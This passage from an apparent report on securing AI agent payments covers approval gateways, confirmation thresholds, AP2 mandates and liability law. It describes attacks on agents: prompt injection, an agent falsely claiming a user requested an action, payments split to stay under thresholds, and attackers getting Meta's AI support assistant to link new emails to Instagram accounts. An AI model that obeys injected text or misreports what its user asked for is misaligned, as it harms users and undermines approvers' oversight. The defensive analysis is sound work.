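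French figures for 2025 mostly describe the months before the rule took effect. The fraud rate for instant transfers fell from 46 to 41 euros per 100,000 euros, according to the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), but the amount sent this way more than doubled, so losses still rose. Across all payment methods, fraud in which criminals manipulated the payer rose 34% to 516 million euros, according to the Banque de France's *À l’occasion de son dixième anniversaire, l’Observatoire salue la maîtrise globale* (2026).

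A Latvian survey from February 2026 provides more direct but less reliable evidence. According to Latvijas Banka, about two-thirds of respondents had noticed the check, and half of those said such services had helped prevent incorrect transfers. The answers depend on memory and do not separate fraud from typing errors.

All these figures come from systems where a person can ignore the warning. A gateway that refuses to pay without a match might prevent more fraud, but it would still pay a mule account if the criminal had put the account holder's name in the supplier record.

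### Genuine credentials and unwanted actions

Even correct information from a reliable record does not show that anyone wanted the action. An agent might pay a real supplier twice, or pay $48,000 for a $4,800 invoice, and the supplier's name would still match the record. A company might control its website and have an approved account for security testing, but not want a test on the day it launches a product.

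A program can check whether someone approved an action only if there is a record of that decision. For a payment, the record could be a signed mandate, or a purchase order that lists the supplier and amount and that the agent cannot edit. For a penetration test, it could be a signed agreement that lists the systems and dates. Someone has to create these records beforehand, so a lookup avoids an interruption only when people have already made the decision.

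### Legitimate users without the credential

These checks can also reject people whose claims are true. A freelance tester may have a client's written permission but no access to the client's DNS settings. A supplier may trade under a different name from the one on its bank account, so a genuine invoice produces a "no match" result.

Vetting excludes some users for reasons unrelated to their honesty. Anthropic accepts individual applicants, such as independent researchers, only for Defense Access. It may reject an organization because of the legal environment where it operates, or because it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some individual users' access after a technical error in its verification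 process and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

Allowing exceptions to domain verification brings back the problem of judging an unverified claim. AWS lets customers who cannot verify a domain open a support case and explain why they are authorized to test it. An attacker can write the same explanation as an honest freelancer, so the person handling the case would need to make a callback to the website's owner to tell them apart.

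## Which actions should need confirmation

A gateway can check some claims against a record. When it can't, it must either hold the action until a person confirms it or let it proceed. Confirming every such action would take up staff time and delay legitimate work, but without any confirmation, every forged instruction would take effect. A company can decide whether to hold an action by comparing the average cost of holding it with the average cost of letting it proceed.

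### A rule for when to ask

Consider one kind of action, such as a supplier payment of a certain size. The comparison needs six quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the action is unauthorized, given what the gateway can see.
- *L* is the loss that nobody can recover if an unauthorized action goes through.
- *d* is the catch rate.
- *c* is the cost of asking, mostly the approver's time.
- *f* is the false refusal rate.
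- *V* is the cost of a wrong refusal, such as a late fee or the work of submitting the payment again.

If the gateway does not ask, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the approver still misses some unauthorized actions, which leaves an expected loss of *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. The company also pays *c* for each question, and wrong refusals add (1 − *p*)*fV* on average. Asking is therefore cheaper when

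*pL* > *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*fV*

which simplifies to

*p* · *d* · *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *V*

The left side is the loss that asking prevents, and the right side is the cost of asking. Dividing by *p* · *d* gives the break-even loss, above which the gateway should ask.

Suppose one payment in 2,000 is unauthorized and a wrong refusal costs $20. The approver catches 76% of bad payments and refuses 14% of good ones, roughly the error rates used above for two approvers. Each decision takes 33 seconds of a $60-an-hour employee's time, or $0.55. Then

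break-even *L* = (0.55 + 0.9995 × 0.14 × 20) / (0.0005 × 0.76) ≈ $8,800

Wrong refusals account for $2.80 of the $3.35 cost of each question. The break-even loss would fall only to about $7,400 if the approver's time were free, but to about $2,500 if a clearer screen cut wrong refusals to 2%.

The result depends heavily on *p*, which is also the hardest quantity to estimate.

| Share of actions that are unauthorized | Break-even loss |
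|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $441,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $44,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | $8,800 |
| 1 in 100 | $440 |
| 1 in 20 | $84 |

Payment statistics give a rough idea of *p* for human payers. In the second half of 2024, about 0.014% of card payments and 0.003% of credit transfers in the European Economic Area were fraudulent, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). Those rates would put the break-even loss at about $31,000 for cards and $147,000 for transfers. But the rates do not describe payments made without a strong identity check, because most credit transfers, by value, had already passed one. They also do not describe payments by an agent that acts on text from strangers.

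*L* depends on who pays for the fraud. Customers bore around 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024 but only 38% of those from card fraud. At those average shares, a customer would bear $8,500 of a $10,000 loss by transfer and $3,800 of the same loss by card. A company might therefore set a lower confirmation threshold for its agent's transfers than for its card payments.

### What the rule leaves out

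A company that counts only its own losses will ask for confirmation too rarely. If its agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the customers bear much of the harm. The company can include their losses in *L*, but it would have to assign those losses a monetary value.

The rule also treats *p* as fixed, although attackers choose what to attempt. If a gateway requires confirmation only for payments above $8,800, an attacker who knows this will request $8,700. Cyprus Mail reports that card fraud often consists of repeated small payments meant to avoid detection or to use exemptions from identity checks. A company can make a threshold harder to exploit by also requiring confirmation for a random sample of smaller payments.

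The catch rate isn't fixed either, because an approver who receives many requests may read each one less carefully. An extra question can therefore add to the losses from other actions. Suppose the approver already reviews ten payments of $50,000 a day. With *p* at 1 in 2,000, the expected unauthorized loss among them is $250 a day. If one more daily question lowers the catch rate by one percentage point, it adds $2.50 to the $3.35 that the question already costs, and the break-even loss rises from $8,800 to about $15,400. The one-point drop is an assumption, but it illustrates how asking about minor actions can weaken the protection for major ones.

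### Features of a high-risk action

A gateway seldom knows *p* or *L* for a single action, but it can see features that change them. Suppose 90% of unauthorized payments go to an account the company has never paid before, compared with 5% of genuine payments. These are illustrative figures, not measurements. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a payment to a new account is unauthorized is

*p* = (0.0005 × 0.9) / (0.0005 × 0.9 + 0.9995 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0089

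or about 1 in 112, and the break-even loss falls to about $490. For a familiar account, *p* is about 1 in 19,000 and the break-even loss is about $84,000. A single threshold of $8,800 would ask too little about new accounts and too much about familiar ones.

The table applies the same reasoning to six features.

| Feature | Effect on the rule | What the gateway can check |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action | Raises *L*, because nobody can undo the harm | Whether a backup or a recall procedure exists |
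| New recipient | Raises *p* | Whether a person has confirmed this account or address before |
| Large size | Raises *L*, and an unusual size also raises *p* | The amount compared with this customer's past payments |
| Data leaving the organization | Raises *L*, because nobody can take back what a stranger has read | Whether any destination is outside the organization |
| Change to credentials or contact details | *L* includes everything the new holder could do | Password resets, new keys, phone numbers and recovery addresses |
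| Change to the approval rules | Lowers *d* for later actions, possibly to zero | Edits to thresholds, trusted lists or the list of approvers |

A company can sometimes make an action reversible instead of requiring confirmation for it. If deleted files stay in a recovery folder for 30 days, a wrong deletion does little harm, and the agent can delete files without interrupting anyone. The agent must not be able to empty that folder.

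The gateway should identify a recipient by account number, not name. The forged $48,000 invoice names a supplier the company has paid for years, and only the account is new. The gateway should also not treat an account as familiar just because the agent has paid it once. Otherwise an attacker could start with a payment too small to need confirmation and follow it with a large one.

An agent can leak data through actions that appear only to read it. When an agent opens a web page, the site's operator sees the requested address, and an attacker can get the agent to put confidential text in that address. The few AgentDojo attacks that got past the trusted card used such actions.

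The risk of changing the approval rules is easy to underestimate because no money moves at the time. If a company makes 1,000 payments of $50,000 each year, the earlier figures give an expected unauthorized loss of $25,000 a year without confirmation, and confirming every payment prevents $19,000 of it. Turning confirmation off would cost the company at least that $19,000 a year, and probably far more, because an attacker who turned it off would then attempt unauthorized payments. An agent that pays invoices has little reason to change these rules, so a request to do so is suspicious, and wrongly refusing it does almost no harm. The simplest safeguard is to give the agent no way to change them.

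### Contact changes and the Instagram takeovers

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support tool that Meta had built for locked-out users. The campaign ran for nearly seven weeks and may have affected 20,225 accounts, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over 20,000 accounts, Meta discloses*.

Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, describes the method, based on a video the attackers posted on Telegram. The attacker used a connection that appeared to come from near the account owner's home town, asked for a password reset and chose to chat with the AI assistant. The attacker then told the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let the attacker set a new password. Attackers briefly defaced accounts including those of the Obama White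 House and a senior member of the US Space Force.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, states that the AI support tool worked as intended, but a bug in separate code meant that the system did not check whether the email address matched the one on the account. If so, a more suspicious model might not have prevented the attacks, because the missing check belonged in ordinary software. Whether or not that explanation is right, the system sent its confirmation to an address supplied by the person making the request, which is the same mistake a payment clerk makes by calling the phone number in a suspicious email.

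A threshold based on money would have let all of these requests through, since a new email address costs nothing. The attackers gained full use of each account, including its private messages and possibly linked services. Some of the stolen accounts had short names that the attackers valued at more than half a million dollars. The apparent location did not help either, because attackers can easily fake it, and they have a reason to if a gateway skips the confirmation question whenever the user seems to be at home.

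Two-factor authentication limited the damage. Meta reports that attackers could log in after the reset only if the owner had not turned it on, and the attackers said their method failed on accounts that had it. Krebs on Security concludes that even a code sent by text message would probably have stopped them. Such a code goes to a phone the owner registered earlier, so choosing a new email address does not redirect it.

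Meta plans to compare the address with existing account information before any reset. This would stop the attack, but it would not help an honest user who has lost access to the old address. A wrong refusal does that user far more than $20 of harm, since recovering an Instagram account can take weeks. One compromise would be to notify every contact already on file and delay the change for several days, giving the real owner time to object.

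### Exemptions in European payment law

European payment providers must normally apply strong customer authentication, which requires at least two separate kinds of proof, such as a password and a registered phone. The European Commission's technical rules list payments that providers may exempt, and providers have worked with these published thresholds for years.

| Kind of payment | When the provider may skip the check | When the check returns |
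|---|---|---|
| Small online payment | The amount is at most €30 | Earlier payments since the last check exceed €100 in total, or five in number |
| Contactless payment in a shop | The amount is at most €50 | Earlier contactless payments exceed €150 in total, or five in number |
| Payment to a trusted payee | The payer has put the payee on a list | The payer creates or changes the list |
| Recurring payment | The amount and payee stay the same | The payer starts or changes the series |
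| Low-risk online payment | The provider's fraud rate is low enough for the amount | The fraud rate rises too far, or a warning sign appears |

For small and contactless payments, the provider has to apply only one of the two caps, either on the total amount or on the number of payments. On a literal reading, a thief using the small-payment exemption could take at most €130 under the amount cap, or €180 under the number cap, before the next check. The caps matter more than the €30 limit, because without them a thief could repeat a €30 payment indefinitely.

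The exemption for trusted payees follows the same logic as the table of risky features. Ordinary payments to a listed payee need no new check, but any change to the list does. An agent could therefore pay regular suppliers without a new check, as long as it cannot itself confirm additions to the list.

The annex to the European Commission's (2018) regulation lets providers exempt larger low-risk payments only if they have less fraud.

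| Largest exempt payment | Highest allowed fraud rate, cards | Highest allowed fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Multiplying each fraud rate by its payment limit gives the expected fraud on a payment of average risk, which is at most 15 cents for cards and 2.5 cents for transfers. At $3.35 a question, the decision rule would exempt payments this safe, along with many that European law does not exempt. The law is stricter partly because customers who confirm their own purchases probably make few wrong refusals, so asking them costs less. The fraud rates are low partly because the checks exist, so a company that stopped asking because it had seen little fraud might soon see more.

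To use the exemption, the provider must keep its fraud rate low and analyze each payment in real time. It must apply the full check if it finds a warning sign, such as abnormal spending, unusual device information, malware or a high-risk payee location. If its fraud rate stays above the limit for two consecutive quarters, the provider loses the exemption for that range of payments. It can use the exemption again after one quarter at or below the limit.

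A company could apply a similar rule to its agent and allow unconfirmed payments only while the measured rate of bad ones stays low. But one company usually makes too few payments to measure a rare event. If an agent makes 500 payments in a quarter and none turn out to be unauthorized, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1 in 170. A vendor that runs the same agent for thousands of companies could measure the rate much better.

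Comparing confirmed with unconfirmed actions would make a well-targeted confirmation rule look harmful. The EBA and ECB, for example, found that credit transfers with strong authentication had a higher fraud rate than those without it, probably because providers require it for riskier and larger transfers. A fairer test would be to require confirmation for a random sample of similar actions and compare the results with the rest.

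These thresholds are due to change. The Council of the EU adopted new payment legislation on October 29, 2026, and its main regulation will take effect in stages 18 to 21 months after publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*. New technical standards will then replace the current ones and adjust the exemptions, possibly with different thresholds for consumers and businesses, according to *PSD3 and PSR* by the law firm A&L Goodbody.

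### Patco v. People's United Bank

Setting the threshold close to zero can also weaken security. The First Circuit, a US federal appeals court, described how this happened to a construction company in Maine in *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012).

Patco used online banking mainly for its weekly payroll. The payments went out on Fridays from the same office computers and never exceeded $36,635. The bank's software gave each transaction a risk score between 0 and 1,000. Customers had to answer security questions if the score passed 750 or the payment was over a set amount, at first $100,000. In June 2008, the bank lowered that amount to $1, so Patco had to answer the questions for every payment.

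The answers never changed, so anyone who learned them could reuse them. A keylogger, malware that records typing, could now capture them at the next payroll. Under the old setting, Patco might never have typed them while its computer was infected. The supplier of the scoring software had warned in 2005 against relying on frequent questions without further controls.

In May 2009, thieves who had a Patco employee's password and the answers to the security questions made six withdrawals totaling $588,851. The bank blocked or recovered $243,407, which left Patco with a loss of $345,444 (*L* in the decision rule). The withdrawals had risk scores between 563 and 790, whereas Patco's usual scores ranged from 10 to 214. Nobody at the bank reviewed the scores or called the company. Patco learned of the thefts six days after they began, from a mailed notice about payments that had bounced.

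The court held that the bank had substantially increased the risk of fraud by asking security questions on every transaction of $1 or more. The new threshold also made the risk score useless, because a suspicious payment now prompted the same questions as an ordinary one. The court found the security procedure commercially unreasonable because of all the failures together, including the lack of any review or notice. It sent the case back to the lower court and left open what duties Patco might have had.

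Restoring the old $100,000 threshold would still have missed two of the withdrawals, for $99,068 and $91,959, and their risk scores of 720 and 563 were also too low to trigger a question. A threshold based on Patco's own history would have flagged all six, because each scored more than twice Patco's previous maximum. The court criticized the bank for using one threshold for all its commercial customers.

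Frequent questions caused harm in this case by exposing a reusable secret, not by tiring the approver. That would not happen with an agent's gateway that accepts only a fresh signature from the user's phone. The damage to the risk score applies more directly to agents. If a gateway sends the same approval request for a routine payroll and for a transfer to a stranger, the approver gets no sign that the transfer deserves more attention.

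### What current agents ask about

Commercial agents differ more in how often they ask for confirmation than in which actions they list as risky. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026, before OpenAI launched its dots.

| Product | How it asked for permission |
|---|---|
| Claude and Codex | Asked the user by default, and also appeared to use a model to review some actions |
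| Claude Cowork | Asked the user at least some of the time |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked about every action covered by a permission setting, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Offered no permission settings for its remote browser |

Michael and Roesner conclude that these products tend toward one of two extremes. Some give users a lot of control but interrupt them constantly, while others interrupt less but give users little say in, or insight into, what the agent may do. They base this on using the products, since no vendor publishes the code.

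They also argue that no vendor can write one list that is correct for every user. In their example, a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines would block a user who wants to book through a specialist travel agency, and would allow too much for a user who never wants to share a passport number. In terms of the decision rule, *L* and *V* differ between users. But letting users write their own lists takes effort, and earlier research that they cite found that people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them.

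Academic designs usually try to spare users the effort of specifying permissions. Of the 21 systems in the survey, 12 reduced this effort, for example by accepting rules in plain language or predicting them from context. Only three relied on asking the user during the task. One weakness of predicting rules is that an attacker may be able to influence the context.

The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built has a more explicit list. By default, it can require approval for a first-time recipient, an amount over a threshold, a destructive action such as a deletion, or an action the user did not request. It always requires approval for a tool whose inputs have not been defined in advance, because it cannot determine what the tool will do. It also requires approval once a user's agents have taken five actions other than reading, or moved $200, within ten minutes. The European caps are similar,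 but their counters reset only after a new check, while the gateway counts only the last ten minutes. Both are meant to catch large actions that have been split into small ones.

Of the six features above, this list directly covers recipients, size and destructive actions. Changes to contact details or approval rules would need their own entries, since they may involve neither an amount nor a new recipient.

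### Three policies in a simulation

Kodathala and colleagues also simulated what happens when a gateway requires confirmation for more or fewer actions. They ran 21,840 trials with tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, grouped into sessions of ten tasks. To represent fatigue, they made the simulated approver more likely to approve with each request.

| Policy | Attack success per session |
|---|---|
| Ask about nothing | 0.62 |
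| Ask about everything | 0.35 |
| Ask only about amounts and new payees | 0.31 |

Most of the attacks that beat the selective policy never reached the approver. Actions that the gateway allowed without asking accounted for 0.25 of the 0.31, and attacks that the approver let through accounted for the remaining 0.06 or so. The selective policy therefore kept the approver far more alert, but it also exempted many harmful actions. A better choice of features might preserve much of that alertness while exempting fewer harmful actions, although the simulation did not test all six features above.

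The narrow difference between 0.35 and 0.31 is not a reason to prefer one policy, because the ranking changed when Kodathala and colleagues varied their assumption about how quickly the simulated approver tired. Asking about everything would work best with an approver who never tired, while one who tired very quickly would need a short list of actions to confirm.

### An agent's claim that the user asked

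The gateway often gets information about a user's request only from the agent. This makes it difficult to skip confirmation for actions the user has already requested, even though doing so would reduce the number of questions and asking again may seem pointless after a user types "send the report to my boss".

An attacker who controls the agent will always claim that the user asked for the action. The claim is therefore at least as likely to accompany an unauthorized action as a genuine one, so it is no reason for the gateway to lower *p*. An agent misled by a planted note may also make the claim in error.

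Kodathala and colleagues tested an agent that wrote something to its memory and falsely reported that a user had requested it. The policy allowed such writes without approval, so no approval screen appeared, and the attack succeeded under every approval design they compared, including their own. Their approval card marks the origin of a request as unverified, and they do not count the agent's report of that origin as a defense.

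The same caution applies to anything else the agent reports about an action, such as its purpose, urgency or risk. A gateway can instead work out the type of action from the tool and its inputs, and look up past recipients in its own records.

A gateway can rely on the user's request if it receives that request directly, for example from an app that sends each message to both the gateway and the agent. If the user named their boss as the recipient, the gateway can then skip confirmation. This works only when the request contains the details that matter. A request to pay the invoices in a folder doesn't specify any accounts, so a payment to a new account would still need confirmation.

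The agent's statement can still be a reason to require confirmation. If an agent reports that nobody requested an action, or that an invoice looks odd, the gateway can hold a payment it would otherwise have allowed. An attacker gains little from triggering extra confirmation requests for one payment, but the gateway would need to limit these requests so that a compromised agent could not wear the approver down.

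## Limits and mandates approved in advance

A gateway that requests approval for fewer actions still has to reach the user while the agent is working, which may be in the middle of the night. The user can instead sign a mandate in advance, which states what the agent may do without further approval and within what limits. The user signs it through the same separate channel that would otherwise carry each approval. The agent can then act alone within those limits, but needs the user's approval for anything outside them.

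### What the user signs under AP2

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for mandates in online shopping. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away (Aviv, Gandh et al., *Beyond the Mandate*, 2026).

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the credential provider (such as a digital wallet that holds the user's card) what the agent may pay. Either kind is closed if it covers one finished purchase and open if it only sets limits.

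A user who is present signs closed mandates:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout that records its contents.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code and not by a language model.
3. The screen displays the purchase. The user confirms their identity, for example with a fingerprint, and agrees.
4. The trusted surface has both mandates signed. Each contains a digital fingerprint of the merchant's checkout, so neither works for a different cart.
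5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

This procedure combines trusted rendering with effect binding, but the signature does not always come from the user's own key. AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign with the provider's key after the user gives approval on the provider's screen. A merchant then has to trust the provider's claim that the user agreed.

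### An open mandate for a flight

Suppose a user wants one ticket to Lisbon for at most $400, flying before March 1, and leaves the agent to watch fares until the end of January. The user can't approve a specific purchase yet, so the trusted surface displays the limits and the user signs open mandates. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the available limits.

| What the user wants | How AP2 can express it | Who checks it |
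|---|---|---|
| One ticket | Acceptable item numbers and a quantity of one | Merchant |
| Only from two named airlines | A list of allowed merchants and a list of allowed payees | Merchant and credential provider |
| At most $400 | A maximum of 40,000 cents | Credential provider |
| Paid with one particular card | A list of allowed payment methods | Credential provider |
| Paid for by January 31 | A latest payment date | Credential provider |
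| Flying before March 1 | No ready-made limit | Nobody, unless the item numbers cover only suitable flights |

The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them. When a $380 fare appears, the airline signs a checkout. The agent writes closed mandates for that ticket, signs them with its own key, and sends them with the open ones. The credential provider and the airline then check the purchase against the limits. AP2 requires them to do this in ordinary code, even if a language model handles the rest of their communication.

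AP2's limits are weakest on travel dates, because its date limit applies to the day of payment. A ticket bought in January for a flight in June would pass a January date limit. The user could list the item numbers of suitable flights, but would have to know them in advance. Developers can also define new kinds of limit, including one for travel dates. An airline whose software does not recognize the new limit must treat it as failed, which is safe but means the user has to step in again.

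### When the agent reaches a limit

If the cheapest ticket costs $430, the credential provider should refuse to issue a token. The refusal is final for that attempt, and the user would have to approve the ticket directly or sign a new mandate. If the airline or the credential provider cannot tell whether a purchase meets a limit, it can return a different error and ask for the user's direct approval. A merchant that doubts it can meet the user's request may also require confirmation.

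To keep a mandate for one ticket from being used to buy two, AP2 forbids the agent to try a second purchase under the same mandate unless it has received a signed rejection of the first. But the agent may not follow this rule, since AP2 assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The documentation suggests that ordinary code should control the agent's key and refuse to sign overlapping purchases. Credential providers may also reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 does not require them to. Without either check, an attacker could make the agent buy a $380 ticket from each airline.

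AP2 recommends giving a mandate the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish. The sample mandates last an hour, but the flight mandate has to last for weeks. The agent should also let users manage their active mandates. The expiry time is more dependable than cancellation, because an agent under an attacker's control might ignore a cancellation.

The agent also drafts the limits that the user signs. A misled agent could propose a maximum of $4,000 and a longer list of merchants. The screen would display those limits accurately, so the user would have to notice that they were too wide.

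### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent records what a user authorized as a chain of signed limits, according to Kodathala and colleagues. AP2 builds a similar chain, from the open mandate to the closed one. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and made it compatible with AP2, so the two are not really competitors. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops passkey standards, describes Verifiable Intent as a way for users to authorize and control an agent's actions, and AP2 as also covering how the transaction takes place.

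In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop common standards from both. Card companies are working on a related problem, which is that a bank receiving a card payment does not normally learn what the customer told an agent to buy. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for agent payments and asked for comments. The framework would let companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

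Consumer products have been slower to give up individual approvals. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 when they tested it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, and its agents still need the user to approve every purchase (Wagman, 2026, *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*).

### Keeping a grant narrow

Kodathala and colleagues' gateway offers a smaller form of mandate, which they call a grant. A user who is approving an action on their phone can tick "allow similar", and the same passkey signature then covers both the action and the grant. The grant follows strict rules:

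- Every argument keeps the value the user approved, unless the grant expressly frees it and sets a bound.
- Only amounts and free text can be freed. The amount has a maximum and the text has a maximum length.
- Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses are never free.
- The grant has a maximum number of uses, a maximum total and an expiry time.
- It works for only one tool and one session.

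Suppose a user approves an $80 payment to a supplier and allows similar ones. The agent could later pay $60 to the same account with a different reference, but not $60 to another account. Fixing the recipient removes most of the reason to attack, because a criminal gains little by having the agent overpay a genuine supplier. This does not help if the first payment went to the criminal's account, since the approval would then cover further payments to it.

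An AP2 mandate restricts only what its limits mention, so a mandate with no list of payees allows any payee, whereas a grant fixes everything it does not mention. The grant is safer, but it would be useless for the flight, because the user cannot fix the details of a ticket that the agent has not found yet. The gateway builds a grant from the action the user has just approved, but under AP2 the agent proposes the limits.

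Kodathala and colleagues also proved in Tamarin that a grant permits payments only with the approved tool and to the approved recipient, up to the approved amount and the maximum number of uses. The guarantee about what the user approved depends on the same three assumptions as their proof for single approvals. The proof does not cover free text, so an agent could still put confidential information in a message to an approved recipient.

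### Limits on the total

A limit on each action gives little protection if the agent can repeat the action. With the $8,800 threshold from the earlier example, an attacker could split the forged $48,000 invoice into six payments of $8,000, none of which would need confirmation.

In Kodathala and colleagues' scripted trials, this kind of splitting always succeeded when the gateway had no limit on the total and never succeeded when the gateway added up recent actions, as the ten-minute caps described earlier do. An existing grant cannot replace the approval those caps require.

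The scripted attack did not test a patient attacker. A cap of $200 per ten minutes limits how fast money can leave, but not how much leaves in the end. If no other rule applied, an agent that stayed just within the limit could move $1,200 an hour, or $28,800 a day. A grant therefore also needs a maximum for its whole life. If it allows *n* payments of at most *a* each, with a total of at most *C*, then

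largest possible loss = min(*n* · *a*, *C*)

If a grant allows twelve payments of up to $400 each but limits the total to $1,000, the maximum loss is $1,000. Without the total limit, it would be $4,800. A company that uses the earlier decision rule should count the maximum loss under the whole grant as *L* when someone signs it, not the size of a single payment.

Enforcing a budget also requires someone to keep a running total. AP2 lets a user set a budget for repeated purchases, but Kodathala and colleagues found that the reference software enforces it only if the company using the software stores past spending and passes it back. Otherwise, two $600 payments would both be allowed under a $1,000 budget, because each is below the limit on its own. A mandate that allows cards from two credential providers could have the same problem, since each provider might know only about its own payments.

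### Grants and careless approvers

A grant applies one decision to many actions, so its value depends on how carefully the user makes that decision. One of Kodathala and colleagues' simulated attacks tries to use one approval for a different recipient. Grants made this attack more successful against a careless approver but stopped it against a more attentive one.

| Simulated approver | Attack success without a grant | Attack success with a grant |
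|---|---|---|
| Reads the card but sometimes overlooks a change | 20% | 0% |
| Often approves without reading | 30% | 70% |

Without a grant, the attentive approver had to spot the changed recipient on a new card and missed it 20% of the time. With a grant, the gateway checked the recipient instead, and it does not miss a change. The careless approver did worse with a grant because one thoughtless approval also covered the grant's later uses. Each figure comes from only 20 trials with assumed error rates, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

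These results suggest asking for grants rarely and making people slow down when they sign one. A company could require a second approver for any new grant, much as European law requires a fresh check when a customer adds a trusted payee. The simulations don't show how many questions grants would eliminate. In the AgentDojo tests, grants had no effect because none of the users' tasks repeated a similar action.

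### Valid signatures on unwanted purchases

Aviv and colleagues argue that valid signatures do not show that a purchase matches what the user meant. AP2 protects a mandate after someone has signed it, but not the product listings, tool results and messages that the agent read beforehand. An attacker can therefore influence the agent's choice without altering the signatures. For example, a dishonest travel site might persuade the agent that a $395 flight with two stops is the only one left, when a direct flight costs $310. The $395 ticket would pass all the checks because it is within every limit.

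Researchers catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one of five ways of deploying it. They then demonstrated attacks covering all eight on a test system they had built. The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against a commercial service with its own defenses.

According to AP2, the limits keep the worst case small even when the agent chooses badly. That argument is fair for a narrow mandate. The Lisbon traveler can lose at most $400 if the checks against a second purchase work, and a mandate for a particular pair of shoes leaves an attacker even less to influence. The argument is much weaker for a request like "plan a family vacation for $5,000", because almost any set of bookings would satisfy the limit.

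More detailed mandates could help with some of this. Wagman, who founded an AI company, suggests including users' priorities and conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". An airline's software could check whether a ticket is refundable, but an agent would still have to judge whether a hotel is pleasant, because that is hard to check automatically. Longer mandates also take more effort to read, and a user who skims one may sign limits they did not want.

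### Inconsistencies between the steps

Mandates can also fail if the companies involved check their own steps but not how the steps fit together. Jiang, Yu and colleagues used Tamarin to examine AP2 and three other protocols in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026). They asked, for example, whether one credential could cause several payments, and whether a merchant could deliver a service without a matching payment.

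The 86 tests reproduced 46 known or calibration cases and found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies. These are spread across the protocols, and each shows that the written rules permit an outcome that a security property forbids. They are not 40 working attacks on AP2. The researchers confirmed ten representative findings with working code or similar evidence. For each violation they kept, they added the missing rule to their model and showed that the property then held, so the problems seem fixable.

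Kodathala and colleagues' tests of AP2 were more favorable. The reference software rejected all their attempts to change a signed payment. It also identifies payees by number, not name, so a misleading name cannot redirect the money. But the sample approval card shows only a name the merchant chose, so two different payees could look the same.

AP2's documentation defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one example gives a maximum of 100.50, apparently in dollars. A developer who confused the two units could set a limit 100 times too high.

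### Who bears the loss

A mandate makes it easier to tell when an agent has exceeded its authority. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user tells an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer accepted an access token that the user may have approved weeks earlier, and only the agent's provider had a record of the instruction not to buy. If the retailer had required a mandate for this specific purchase, the agent would have had none to present.

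The harder case is a purchase that the mandate allows but the user did not want, such as a nonrefundable ticket for the wrong weekend. Under current consumer law, the user would probably bear that loss at first, because the main protections cover unauthorized payments.

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. A transfer is unauthorized only if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. If the consumer gave someone access to the account, that person's transfers generally do not count as unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank to stop them. Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50, but a charge is not unauthorized if the person making it had actual, implied or apparent authority. A signed mandate would be strong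 evidence of authority under either rule. Customers can also dispute a charge when a merchant fails to deliver goods as agreed, but the airline would have supplied the ticket the agent ordered.

In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive applies until the new legislation takes effect. It requires banks to refund unauthorized payments, but a payment is authorized if the payer consented to it or to a series that includes it. Payers can also claim a refund of some payments started through the merchant if they did not approve an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. A $380 ticket under a $400 limit would be unlikely to qualify. EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, but this right does not cover plane tickets.

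Businesses have less protection, because under the US rules for business transfers described earlier, a payment that an agent sends with the company's credentials would probably count as the company's order.

None of these laws was written for purchases chosen by software. The US rules refer to a "person" with authority, and it is unclear whether that means the agent's provider or whether the agent is only the consumer's tool. It is also unclear whether a user has authorized a purchase if planted text led the agent to a criminal's shop but the price was within the limit. AP2's mandates and receipts can show what the user signed and what each company received, but AP2 leaves dispute resolution to others. If the purchase was within the limits, that evidence may mostly help the merchant.

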